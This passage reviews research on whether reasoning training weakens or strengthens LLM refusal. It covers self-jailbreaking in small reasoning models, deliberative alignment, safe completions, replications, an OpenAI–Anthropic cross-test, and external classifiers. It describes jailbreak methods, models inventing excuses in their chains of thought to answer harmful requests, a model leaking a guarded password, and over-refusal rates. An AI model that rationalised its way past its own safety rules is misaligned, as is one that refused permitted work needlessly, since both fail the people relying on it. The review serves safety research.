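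A related worry is that models with stronger reasoning give more useful answers when they do comply with harmful requests. Yong and Bach cite a 2025 safety assessment of R1 by Zhou and colleagues, who found that the potential harm from unsafe answers grows with a model's reasoning ability. The grading scale for StrongREJECT shows why this is plausible. To score 5, an answer must set out clear steps, anticipate problems and discuss alternatives. Reasoning training encourages these habits in mathematics and programming, and nothing limits them to harmless subjects. The attack success rate doesn't measure this difference because it counts a vague answer and an expert one equally. A model that complies with fewer harmful requests than its predecessor could still be more dangerous if the answers it does give are more useful.

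For now this is mostly a concern about larger models. Typical harmful answers from s1.1-7B were outlines with gaps. GPT-5 judged their accuracy by reading them, so even a high score wouldn't prove that the instructions work.

### Cheap repairs

In small models, it is fairly easy to restore refusal without giving up the reasoning, which suggests that learning to reason does not necessarily destroy refusal.

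Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from the original Qwen chat model on the same 1,000 problems, but added examples of careful reasoning about safety. These came from STAR-1, a collection of 1,000 such examples based on AI companies' usage policies. Fifty of them, chosen at random, were enough to raise the refusal rate above 95 per cent on the safety tests, and the model did as well as before in mathematics and science. Because only the safety data changed, the result suggests that s1.1 lost its refusals largely because its training included no safety examples.

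About 37 per cent of the retrained model's safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking, with excuses for answering in the chain of thought, but the model refused anyway. According to Yong and Bach, the new training worked by making the model less compliant overall, so that the excuses no longer led it to answer.

Yin and colleagues repaired two of DeepSeek's distilled models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They wanted to know how few safety examples they needed from about 40,000 in a collection called WildJailbreak. For each example, they calculated how far the refusal score fell from its peak to the end of the chain of thought, then trained the models on the 700 examples with the biggest falls. The table compares this with training on all the examples and on examples picked by a safety classifier. MMLU-Pro is a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Each cell gives the percentage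 for the 8-billion-parameter model, then the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Safety examples used | Attack success, JailbreakBench | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Correct answers, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 / 31.2 | 19.0 / 38.0 | 42.7 / 45.4 |
| 700 with the biggest falls | 5.0 / 3.0 | 6.0 / 6.0 | 41.7 / 44.7 |
| 5,616 picked by a classifier | 4.0 / 1.5 | 6.5 / 1.8 | 40.8 / 43.7 |
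| About 40,000 (all) | 2.5 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 1.0 | 40.7 / 42.9 |

Training on 700 examples removed most of the harmful answers with little loss of other abilities. The full set did better, leaving only a third to a sixth as many failures on WildJailbreak. It also isn't clear that choosing examples by the size of the fall matters much, because the comparison doesn't include 700 random examples. Yong and Bach chose theirs at random, and fifty were enough for their model. Perhaps almost any small set of decent safety examples would work.

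Both repairs look somewhat better than they are. Yin and colleagues took their training examples and one of their two safety tests from the same collection, so that test partly measures how well the models learned a familiar kind of request. The main results for both repairs leave out over-refusal, so they can't show whether the models got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just began refusing more of both.

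Safety training may also weaken reasoning. Training on the full set lowered the MMLU-Pro scores of Yin and colleagues' models by 2.0 and 2.5 points. Kini and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who describe a trade-off between safety training and reasoning ability that they call the "safety tax". Yong and Bach saw no such loss, but they used far fewer examples and mixed them in from the start.

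### Neglect or necessity

The view has a strong and a weak version, and the evidence for the two differs greatly. In the strong version, learning to reason makes a model worse at refusing, whatever else its developers do. In the weak version, a model tends to get worse at refusing if its developers ignore safety while teaching it to reason.

The weak version of this view has good support. In Yong and Bach's tests, refusal collapsed in models from several families after both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, on training material as different as code and puzzles. The evidence is thinner for reinforcement learning than for fine-tuning. Yong and Bach list two models trained to reason only by reinforcement learning, but Nvidia's was built from one of DeepSeek's distilled models, and its weak refusals may come from that model. The only clear case is a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's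 Qwen3.

Some reasoning models don't fit the strong version of this view. Yin and colleagues found little or no refusal cliff in Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning or in Qwen3-Thinking, but Yong and Bach found plenty of self-jailbreaking in Microsoft's smaller Phi-4-mini-reasoning. Both Microsoft models learned to reason, so the difference between them probably comes from their size or the details of their training. OpenAI's o1 and gpt-oss are also exceptions, since they refuse far more reliably than R1.

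There is also direct evidence of neglect. Kini and colleagues found no safety evaluation in the technical reports for s1, DeepScaleR and Qwen3. The developers may have run tests without reporting them, and Qwen3-Thinking refuses fairly well. But Yong and Bach also complain that developers of open reasoning models often train for ability alone, and urge them to include safety examples in the training data.

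The strong version could still be true of models that outside researchers haven't been able to study this way. The largest model in Yong and Bach's tests had 32 billion parameters, and Kini and colleagues couldn't afford to test models with 70 billion. The leading commercial models are probably much larger, and their developers don't publish versions from before and after reasoning training. Experiments on small models can't show whether larger ones would hold on to their refusals better or write more persuasive excuses.

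Even if neglect is the whole explanation, the problem is unlikely to go away on its own. Training on about a thousand harmless problems was enough to remove most of s1.1's refusals, though its developers weren't trying to remove them. Anyone who downloads a chat model that refuses harmful requests and trains it on mathematics could do the same by accident, and would have no reason to notice if they checked only its mathematics scores.

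## The view that reasoning about written rules strengthens refusal

The small models whose refusals collapsed had learned to reason about mathematics, science and code. In December 2024, about a month before the first safety tests of R1, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI argued that a model can also learn to reason about safety rules, and that it will then refuse harmful requests more reliably than a chatbot that doesn't reason.

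### Rules and resemblance

An ordinary chatbot has to answer immediately and has learned what to refuse only from examples, so it judges new requests by how closely they resemble those examples. It therefore fails to recognize harmful requests in unfamiliar forms and treats harmless requests as harmful when they contain an alarming word.

A model that reasons before answering can work out what the user is asking, recall the rule that covers it and check whether the rule applies. In one example from Guan and colleagues, a user disguised a question about hiding payments from the police. OpenAI's o1 worked out the real question in its chain of thought, noted that the user was trying to trick it, recalled that it shouldn't help people break the law, and refused. The disguised text looked nothing like an ordinary harmful request, so a model that relied on resemblance to such requests would have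 had little evidence that it was harmful.

But a model can know how to apply a rule and still not act on it. The reasoning models that Yong and Bach tested could label almost every harmful request correctly, yet they answered most of them. OpenAI's argument therefore depends on training that makes the model act on the rule.

OpenAI decided to train the model to remember the rules rather than include them in every prompt. Guan and colleagues found that o1 models often applied the rules correctly when the prompt contained the text. However, the detailed rules for a single category run to between 5,000 and 10,000 tokens, and the rules for all categories together were too long for the model to process at once. Reading them would also slow down every harmless request, and the model might still miss the relevant part.

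### Deliberative alignment, step by step

OpenAI started with a reasoning model that it had trained only to be helpful, without any safety data. It also had conversations labelled by category, such as extremism, illicit behaviour or self-harm. Each category had its own safety specification, which defined the terms and set out what the model should answer, what it should refuse and what called for a safe completion. The specifications also covered style. A flat refusal, for instance, was to contain only a brief apology and a statement that the model couldn't help.

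OpenAI first generated examples. It gave the model a conversation, the detailed rules for that conversation's category and a summary of the rules for other categories, and told the model to cite the relevant rules while working out its answer. The model produced a chain of thought that discussed the rules and an answer that was supposed to follow them.

A second reasoning model, the judge, then scored each example several times based on the rules, the conversation, the chain of thought and the answer. OpenAI kept the lowest score, because any single reading might miss a problem, and discarded examples that scored badly. Nobody had to write model answers by hand, but some conversations came with notes from people or other models about the right kind of response. OpenAI gave these to the judge as another AI's opinion, which the judge could reject.

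OpenAI then removed the rules from the prompts and used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on the original conversation, the chain of thought and the answer. Because the prompts no longer contained the rules, the model had to learn to recall the relevant ones. Earlier methods had also used written rules, but only to decide which answers were good.

The last step was reinforcement learning. The model answered more safety-related prompts, and the judge, again given the rules, scored its answers.

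In this last step, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI hid the chain of thought from the judge to reduce the chance of encouraging deceptive reasoning. If the judge had scored the chain of thought too, the model could have learned to write reasoning that scored well, whether or not it had anything to do with the answer. The precaution is only partial, because the fine-tuning step had already trained the model to cite the rules in its chain of thought. A chain of thought that mentions a policy is therefore weak evidence that the policy determined the answer.

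### The results for o1 in 2024

OpenAI has long since replaced the models in these tests, but the results are still the main evidence for the method. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult requests for disallowed content | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Resistance to the most effective jailbreaks | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Harmless questions with alarming words (XSTest) | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
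| Other requests that OpenAI's rules allow | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Translating or analysing disallowed text that the user supplies | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

The jailbreak test is demanding. It disguised each of 60 forbidden requests in 35 ways and counted only the 10% of disguises that worked best on each request. OpenAI also had 35 trained reviewers grade answers from four of the models, and their grades agreed with the automatic ones.

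A model that simply refused more often than GPT-4o would have beaten it on the first two tests and lost to it on the other three. Because o1 beat GPT-4o on all five, it seems to have been better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

OpenAI used the reinforcement learning step for o1 but not for o1-preview, which had only the fine-tuning. That may be why o1 was much better at resisting jailbreaks, but the two models also differ in other ways. o1 did slightly worse than o1-preview on three of the other tests.

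Readers can learn little about extremist propaganda from these figures, because the disallowed-content test pools illicit advice with hateful content and other categories, and Guan and colleagues give no separate score for illicit advice or extremism. They print an example of illicit advice in which someone asks how to make a convincing disabled parking permit. o1 identified this as a request for help with forgery, recalled that the rules disallow it, and refused.

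GPT-4o and o1 also differ in much more than their safety training, so the table can't show that reasoning about rules caused the improvement. A smaller experiment comes closer to showing this. The researchers trained a version of o1-mini by deliberative alignment, but removed every safety example that was encoded or in a language other than English. They then tested it on encoded and non-English jailbreaks.

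| Training | Encoded jailbreaks | Jailbreaks in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Safety examples in plain English only | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| All safety examples | 0.95 | 0.68 |

The model did just as well without those examples, as one would expect if it had learned rules rather than what particular requests look like. But the experiment didn't include a model trained on plain refusals to the same English examples, and some of what that model learned might have carried over too. Even the fully trained model failed about a third of the time on jailbreaks in other languages.

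### Three requests about extremist rhetoric

Suppose three people write to a chatbot about the same violent movement. A content moderator pastes in a post and asks whether it is recruitment material and how it influences readers. A novelist wants a scene in which a recruiter wins over a lonely teenager. The third person wants a post to recruit young men into the movement.

A keyword filter would block all three requests or none of them, depending on its list, because they all name the movement and mention recruiting. It would also miss a recruiter who avoided the listed words.

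A model that applies rules has to consider what effect its answer would have. OpenAI's rules on illicit behaviour allow a model to classify, summarise or paraphrase harmful text that the user supplies. If the rules on extremism work the same way, the moderator should get a full answer, since the post already exists and an analysis adds no new propaganda. GPT-4o often got requests of this type wrong, scoring 0.28 compared with 0.89 for o1. The third person should get a refusal, because the text's only purpose is to recruit.

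The novelist is the difficult case. The chatbot can give a safe completion by writing the scene without a speech that someone could cut out and post online. The scene can still show the recruiter's flattery, the teenager's relief at finally having company and the sister who notices that something is wrong. Some novelists will find this too tame, and they have a point, since a novel about radicalisation may need a persuasive speech.

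Claiming to be a novelist helps the recruiter if the chatbot bases its decision on who seems to be asking. The lie is of little use when the decision depends on what the answer contains, because the recruiter gets the same scene a novelist would and can't do much with it.

### Safe completion

OpenAI moved towards this second kind of decision in August 2025. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe a weakness in o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained by deliberative alignment. They asked o3 the same technical question about fireworks in two wordings, and it answered one in full and flatly refused the other. In the printed parts of its chain of thought, o3 treats the first as an engineering calculation and the second as a request for help with an explosive. It could reason about the rules, but it had learned to use them to choose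 between complying and refusing, and its choice depended on what the wording suggested about the user.

GPT-5 received a different kind of training. The fine-tuning examples now showed three types of response: a direct answer, a safe completion that stays general, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. (Under the old style rules, a flat refusal was not supposed to suggest anything.) OpenAI then changed the reward in reinforcement learning to

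r = h · s,

where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it keeps to the safety rules, both between 0 and 1. Separate reward models estimate the two numbers from the prompt and the final answer, without the chain of thought. An answer can earn a high h directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering something safe that serves the user's purpose. The following scores are invented to show how this works for a borderline request.

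| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full working detail | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| General overview with one detail too many | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| General overview with lawful alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The best answer is the most useful one that stays within the rules. This suits requests whose purpose is unclear, because the model no longer has to determine whether the user is a fireworks engineer or a bomber and can give either one the same general answer. But a slight violation also earns four times as much reward here as a bare refusal, so a model that can't find a good safe answer has some incentive to break the rules slightly.

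OpenAI rewrote its rules on illicit behaviour to match. The test used to be whether the user was asking for advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and is now whether the answer would make the harmful act materially easier, which Yuan and colleagues call "meaningful facilitation". For example, the model can answer a question about how car thieves operate with a broad overview of well-known methods, but not with working instructions. Intent still matters when the user states it. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that it would give to anyone else.

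To isolate the effect of this training, Yuan and colleagues built two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one trained on refusals and the other on safe completions, with no other differences. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, though these two models differ in many other ways. The tests used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT users, two thirds of them about illicit behaviour, and other models graded the answers.

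In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers safer when the purpose of the request was unclear and left overall safety about the same on plainly malicious and plainly harmless requests. But on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, which include criminal plans and weapons, the safe-completion model gave unsafe answers slightly more often than the refusal model. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures are probably less severe. The reward formula may help explain them, given how it rewards slight violations. GPT-5 Thinking did not have this problem when compared with o3, and was safer by 9 percentage points on unclear requests and by 10 on malicious ones.

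The failures also became milder, an improvement that an ordinary attack success rate would not measure. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, the graders rated 42.7 per cent of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, but only 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's.

The reported gains in helpfulness warrant more caution. On malicious requests, the safe-completion model gained more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. But a bare refusal scores 1 on that scale and a refusal with some safety advice scores 2, so a large part of the gain may come from longer refusals.

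Yuan and colleagues also had people compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, using their own judgement rather than OpenAI's rules. In the controlled comparison, reviewers rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87 per cent of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answers more helpful 53 per cent of the time and less helpful 30 per cent of the time. The results for GPT-5 Thinking and o3 were similar. Reviewers considered about one in ten answers from the better models unsafe or borderline unsafe, even though the prompts came from ordinary use, not a collection of jailbreaks.

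It is still unclear how well safe completion works for propaganda. Leaving out quantities and steps makes instructions much less useful, but a persuasive text has no such details to remove. A model can describe the themes of recruitment material at a high level, as it might for the moderator, but making a recruitment post vague doesn't stop it from being propaganda. The tests by Yuan and colleagues had no separate category for extremism, so their results can't be used to check this.

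Some researchers want to improve refusals without changing which requests a model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method for doing this that makes refusals more explanatory and constructive.

### Attempts outside OpenAI

OpenAI ran its experiments on large models, using rules and training data that outsiders can't inspect. Academic researchers have tried similar methods on small open-weight models, with mixed results.

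Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) began *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* by asking why plain refusal training fails against jailbreaks. They trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models to refuse illegal requests, and the models did well on plainly worded requests but badly on disguised ones. They then sampled up to 128 answers to each disguised request and counted an attack as a failure if any answer was safe. On that measure, the attack success rate fell by an average of 60 per cent. They concluded that the models already had the knowledge they needed, but that refusal training hadn't taught them to use it consistently.

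That measure is extremely lenient. A model that gives a harmful answer 95 per cent of the time has a more than 99 per cent chance of producing at least one safe answer in 128 attempts. So the result shows only that safe answers were possible.

Their second piece of evidence is better. They borrow an informal result from research on how learning transfers to new situations:

error on new requests ≲ error on training requests + d + λ,

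where d measures how differently the model represents the two kinds of request internally and λ is the error that the model can't avoid. When the researchers plotted the internal states of a refusal-trained model, plainly harmful requests formed a clear group of their own, but disguised ones were mixed up with harmless requests. In other words, d was large. Because the model had only ever had to produce a stock apology, it had learned a shortcut for recognising typical harmful requests and nothing that would help with the rest.

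The remedy by Wang and colleagues resembles deliberative alignment. A model writes out its reasoning under guidelines that tell it to consider matters such as the user's intent and the ethical context. The researchers keep only the examples that follow the guidelines and end in a refusal, then remove the guidelines and train on what remains. They report that models trained this way resisted unfamiliar jailbreaks much better. At first, the model sometimes scored its own reasoning steps for safety but answered regardless of the scores, so the researchers had to add an explicit instruction to base the final response on them. The models trained on mathematics showed the same gap between recognising harm and refusing.

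Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, question whether models should be reasoning about detailed rules. They compare such rules to statutes and suggest that a model also needs precedents, which are worked cases that show how a rule applies. They give the example of a lecturer who wants students to attack a practice website the lecturer owns. A model following a flat rule against helping with cyberattacks would refuse to help with the assignment, but a similar case could show why it is acceptable.

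The experiments used two 8-billion-parameter models, the ordinary chat model Llama 3 and the reasoning model Deepthought. Some versions got either detailed rules or simple rules with cases in the prompt. Others were fine-tuned on 500 examples. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for the StrongREJECT requests, first for Llama and then for Deepthought.

| Treatment | No jailbreak | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
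|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 / 6.2 | 44.4 / 84.0 | 19.4 / 48.7 |
| Rules in the prompt | 2.6 / 1.6 | 78.3 / 55.8 | 62.3 / 26.9 |
| Cases in the prompt | 0.3 / 0.3 | 72.2 / 48.4 | 55.6 / 19.8 |
| Trained on bare refusals | 0.0 / 0.0 | 37.1 / 51.4 | 9.0 / 6.1 |
| Trained to reason about rules | 1.8 / 2.9 | 38.0 / 79.9 | 15.0 / 39.7 |
| Trained to reason from cases | 0.3 / 0.3 | 30.5 / 78.6 | 12.2 / 31.1 |

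Putting rules in the prompt helped Deepthought resist jailbreaks but made Llama much easier to jailbreak. That fits OpenAI's claim that a model must be able to reason before it can use a rule. But putting cases in the prompt instead made Llama almost as vulnerable, so the increase seems to come from the instruction to reason rather than from the rules.

Training on cases worked better than training on rules in every comparison in the table. Some margins are tiny. For Deepthought under the first jailbreak, training on cases prevented four more harmful answers out of 313 than training on rules. The versions with cases also had much simpler rules, so the advantage could come from the cases, the shorter rules or both. Jin and colleagues think long lists of rules make a model concentrate on the listed dangers and overlook others.

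The results of training on bare refusals fit poorly with OpenAI's view. This training protected Deepthought far better against both jailbreaks than training it to reason about rules or from cases, and it protected Llama best against the second jailbreak. But it made the models much less helpful, as they began to refuse harmless requests too. Putting rules in the prompt also made all the models less helpful, partly because innocent words then looked suspicious, as in a request about how to "eliminate" jobs at a company.

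The test used 500 examples and no reinforcement learning, so it differed greatly from what OpenAI did, and the models were small. Jin and colleagues then added reinforcement learning to their case-based method, and report that it reduced both harmful answers and over-refusal.

Small models also tend to learn deliberative alignment from a bigger model's chains of thought rather than their own. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested how well this works using seven teacher models and six students with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Larger teachers gave safer answers themselves but didn't reliably produce safer students. The 14-billion-parameter student lost about half its score on general ability tests after learning from a weak teacher with 1.5 billion parameters.

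The students were also inconsistent. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many of the requests that had got a harmful answer on the first attempt got a safe one more than half the time. They then looked for something that would distinguish the two kinds of answer. For each one they compared the student's internal state at the last token, h_FT, with that of the same model before the safety training, h_base:

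similarity = (h_FT · h_base) / (‖h_FT‖ ‖h_base‖).

A value of 1 means that the two states point in the same direction. Harmful answers tended to score higher, so the student's state was closer to the original model's when it gave them. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe behaviour comes from the original model and remains after the student has learned to reason about safety.

A less interesting explanation is that safety training mainly taught the students to write refusals with reasons, so their refusals will differ from the old model's answers almost by definition. Whichever explanation is right, choosing the least similar of eight answers cut attack success rates by between 28 and 35 per cent on average across three tests, and it still helped after reinforcement learning. But it lowered scores by 8 per cent in mathematics and 11 per cent in general knowledge, and it requires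 generating eight answers instead of one.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Most of the favourable evidence so far comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models. Both companies relaxed some of their outer safeguards, so the results mostly reflect the models themselves. The tests included two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, and two that don't reason before answering, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

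*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the exercise. A version of Claude played the user in more than a thousand long simulated conversations with each model, and another copy scored how far the model cooperated with misuse. When the system prompt encouraged them to, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with clearly harmful requests, such as those for bomb recipes or advice on planning terrorist attacks. The simulated user usually only had to ask. o3 was much more resistant to misuse than either model.

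The report is inconsistent about o4-mini. Its summary rates both o3 and o4-mini as at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models, and lists only GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as a particular concern for misuse. A later passage groups o4-mini with those two as more cooperative with misuse than o3. Anthropic's half therefore supports the claim that o3 resisted misuse better than the models without reasoning, but it isn't a reliable basis for saying the same of o4-mini.

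o3 paid for its caution with more over-refusal than any other model in the test, though only about 4 per cent of its conversations contained a clearly inappropriate refusal. For Claude Sonnet 4 the figure was under 1 per cent.

The Claude results count against the view that reasoning alone explains o3's behaviour. Bowman and colleagues ran the Claude models in these conversations with extended thinking switched off, and Sonnet 4 still seemed about as cautious as o3 about misuse. Anthropic had evidently trained a model to refuse well without a chain of thought. In tests by a second automated tester, which chose its own lines of attack, o3 did no better than the Claude 4 models.

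OpenAI's half of the evaluation used a jailbreak test with 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations each. OpenAI (2025) found that o3, o4-mini and the two Claude 4 models, this time with reasoning on, all resisted well, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly more vulnerable. The Claude models at first appeared slightly weaker than OpenAI's reasoning models, but OpenAI's staff read the answers and attributed most of the difference to errors by the automatic grader, which often marked a polite redirection as a failure.

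OpenAI took the exercise as confirmation that reasoning makes models safer, but it also reported evidence against that conclusion. In one jailbreak scenario, the Claude models did better with reasoning switched off. In another test, Claude Opus 4 had to keep a password secret. It recognised the trick in its chain of thought and concluded that it shouldn't reveal anything, but then included the password in its explanation.

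Like the comparison between o1 and GPT-4o, this exercise can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of training on the rules. Unlike GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini had been through deliberative alignment. Nobody tested a version of o3 that could reason but hadn't been taught the rules.

### What the model learns to reason about

OpenAI did run that experiment on a smaller model, o1-mini. Guan and colleagues trained four versions to reason, giving one safety data during fine-tuning, one during reinforcement learning, one during both and one not at all. The version with safety data in both stages was much better at refusing disallowed requests and resisting jailbreaks than the version with none, and the other two came in between. All four could reason, so the difference came from what they had learned to reason about. The version with no safety training cited the right category of rule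 in only 27 per cent of the cases that called for a flat refusal, compared with 75 per cent for the version with full training. The safety training also increased over-refusal in this experiment, though not in the finished o1.

In the same paper, o1 resisted jailbreaks better when the researchers let it think for longer, while its rate of over-refusal stayed about the same. This directly contradicts part of the opposing view. By contrast, in the models that Yin and colleagues studied, and in the SafeChain experiments, cutting the thinking short made models safer. More thinking can evidently make a model either safer or less safe. A plausible explanation is that o1 had learned to use the extra time to check its rules and so recognize disguised requests, whereas a model that has learned only to solve problems can use it to justify answering. This is not proven, because o1 was probably also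 much more capable than the other models.

The repair of s1.1 also supports this view. Fifty safety examples, in effect a small amount of deliberative alignment, restored the model's refusals. The model has only 7 billion parameters, so its size can't explain the result.

This is a good argument against the claim that learning to reason weakens refusal whatever else a developer does, but if anything it supports the narrower claim that refusal tends to weaken when developers neglect it. It also doesn't show whether reasoning about rules is better than plain refusal training for a model of the same ability. On the small models that Jin and colleagues tested, plain refusals often held up better against jailbreaks, while the reasoning methods did less harm to ordinary use. Guan and colleagues don't report the same comparison for any of OpenAI's models.

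## The view that safeguards must sit outside the model

Even the better-trained models, such as GPT-5 Thinking, give some unsafe answers to ordinary users. Some researchers expect this to continue however good the training gets. They want separate systems to check users' messages and the chatbot's replies, and companies to act against people who keep asking for help with violence.

Proponents mainly argue that a chatbot has to both help its users and guard against them, and that jailbreaks exploit this conflict. A classifier only has to apply a label. Yong and Bach's findings are consistent with this argument, because the reasoning models they studied could recognise harmful requests but answered most of them anyway. Used only as checkers, the same models could have blocked nearly all the harmful requests they answered, at least when the requests weren't disguised.

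Two imperfect layers can also be much stronger than one. If the two fail independently, a jailbreak that gets past the trained refusal half the time and past a classifier one time in twenty will get past both one time in forty. Attackers look for inputs that beat both, so the real success rate will be higher.

DeepSeek's outer layer made R1 far safer, but mostly by refusing requests outright. It is harder to build one that blocks harmful answers without affecting other users.

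### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic has published the most detail about how to do this. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. In the version for chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and acquiring restricted chemicals is not. The permitted list is there to stop the classifier from blocking everything that mentions chemistry.

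The researchers then use language models to turn the rules into training examples. A model not trained to avoid harm writes requests in every category, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers create more examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and disguising them with known jailbreaks, and they use a model to generate further attacks. They also add harmless material from contractors. Finally, they fine-tune two language models on this data, one to check what the user sends and one to check what the chatbot writes.

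The output classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. Training minimises

L = λ·L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p(t₁…t_k)), summed over every position k in the answer.

Here y is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, p is the classifier's estimate of y after the first k tokens, and L_BCE is a penalty that grows as p gets further from y. L_NTP is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly, and λ sets its weight. Including L_NTP helps keep the classifier from overfitting. When p passes a threshold, the service cuts the answer off.

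### The results of January 2025

Anthropic first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it and offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works on nearly every question in a subject. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, though participants did extract some harmful information. The researchers traced one apparent success to the software around the classifier, which had kept sending text for a moment after the classifier flagged it.

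Anthropic's post about the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), acknowledged that the prototype also refused too many harmless requests and took too much computing to run. Sharma and colleagues therefore built an improved version focused on chemical weapons and ran automated tests on it, using jailbreaks kept out of its training. The system refused more than 95 per cent of these attempts with the classifiers and 14 per cent without them. The classifiers therefore stopped at least about 94 per cent of the attempts that the trained refusal let through. They raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the chatbot by 23.7 per cent.

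The prototype survived 3,000 hours of attacks, but only the improved version had the low refusal rate. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* also mentions a bug bounty in which someone found a universal jailbreak. The original paper reports no universal jailbreak, so this one was presumably found in a later challenge.

### The successor of January 2026

In the original design, one classifier checked only the question and another checked only the answer, and testers found ways to disguise questions and answers so that each looked harmless on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer alongside the question as the chatbot writes it.

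Disguising a request also makes the model's answers less accurate. When the researchers applied two disguises to a hard science test, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32.3 per cent with the other. Someone who gets a weapons answer this way may well get a worse one. But the size of the drop varied a lot, so a future disguise might reduce accuracy less.

The exchange classifier took 50 per cent more computing than the old pair. To bring this down, Cunningham and colleagues put a cheap check in front of it, a probe like the one that Yin and colleagues used to follow refusal through a chain of thought. The probe reads numbers that the chatbot has already computed while writing, so it needs almost no computing of its own. For a mid-sized open model, they estimate 377,000 operations per token, against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. If the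 probe's score is high enough, the service sends the exchange to the full classifier and combines the two raw scores:

z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier.

A false alarm from the probe only leads to a second check, so Anthropic can let the probe flag exchanges readily. In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges for that check, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal.

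The table compares the designs. A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got more than five of eight weapons questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Added computing (old design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
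| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The new design adds about 1 per cent to the cost of running a chatbot, down from about 25 per cent with the old one.

The other two gains are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05 per cent refusal rate with the 0.38 per cent of 2025, but in their own comparison the old design refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than the new architecture. The jailbreak rates rest on very few cases, with 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts on the old design and one in 198,000 on the newest. If the newest design were no better than the old one, testers would still have found at most one serious jailbreak about 12 per cent of the time.

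No tester in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the newest design that met the researchers' standard. The same was true of the design in the third row, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and a great deal of effort. A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak is therefore useful evidence that the system is hard to break, but it doesn't show that nobody can break it.

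### Weapons of mass destruction and everything else

All of these tests concern CBRN weapons. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because a non-expert trying to make such a weapon would need many detailed answers, all of them correct, and couldn't check them. If the jailbreak works on only a few of the questions, the project probably stalls.

That reasoning doesn't apply to propaganda. A recruiter needs only one good post and can judge it by reading it. A simple attack plan may also need only a few answers. A classifier that stops most jailbreaks on most questions would seriously hinder a would-be weapons maker but only slightly slow a patient recruiter.

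The method is not limited to weapons. Developers could write a constitution for extremism and train on it, but they would have to separate recruitment from news, history, fiction and moderation work, which is probably harder than separating school chemistry from weapons chemistry. Anthropic's results are not evidence of the same protection against propaganda or ordinary attack planning.

### Classifiers that read the policy

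A constitutional classifier has its rules trained into it, so changing the rules means generating new examples and retraining. OpenAI released an alternative, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the models as open-weight reasoning models that take a policy and content from the user, reason about how the policy applies to the content, and give a label. A company can change the rules by editing the policy text, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* points out that this makes updates quick.

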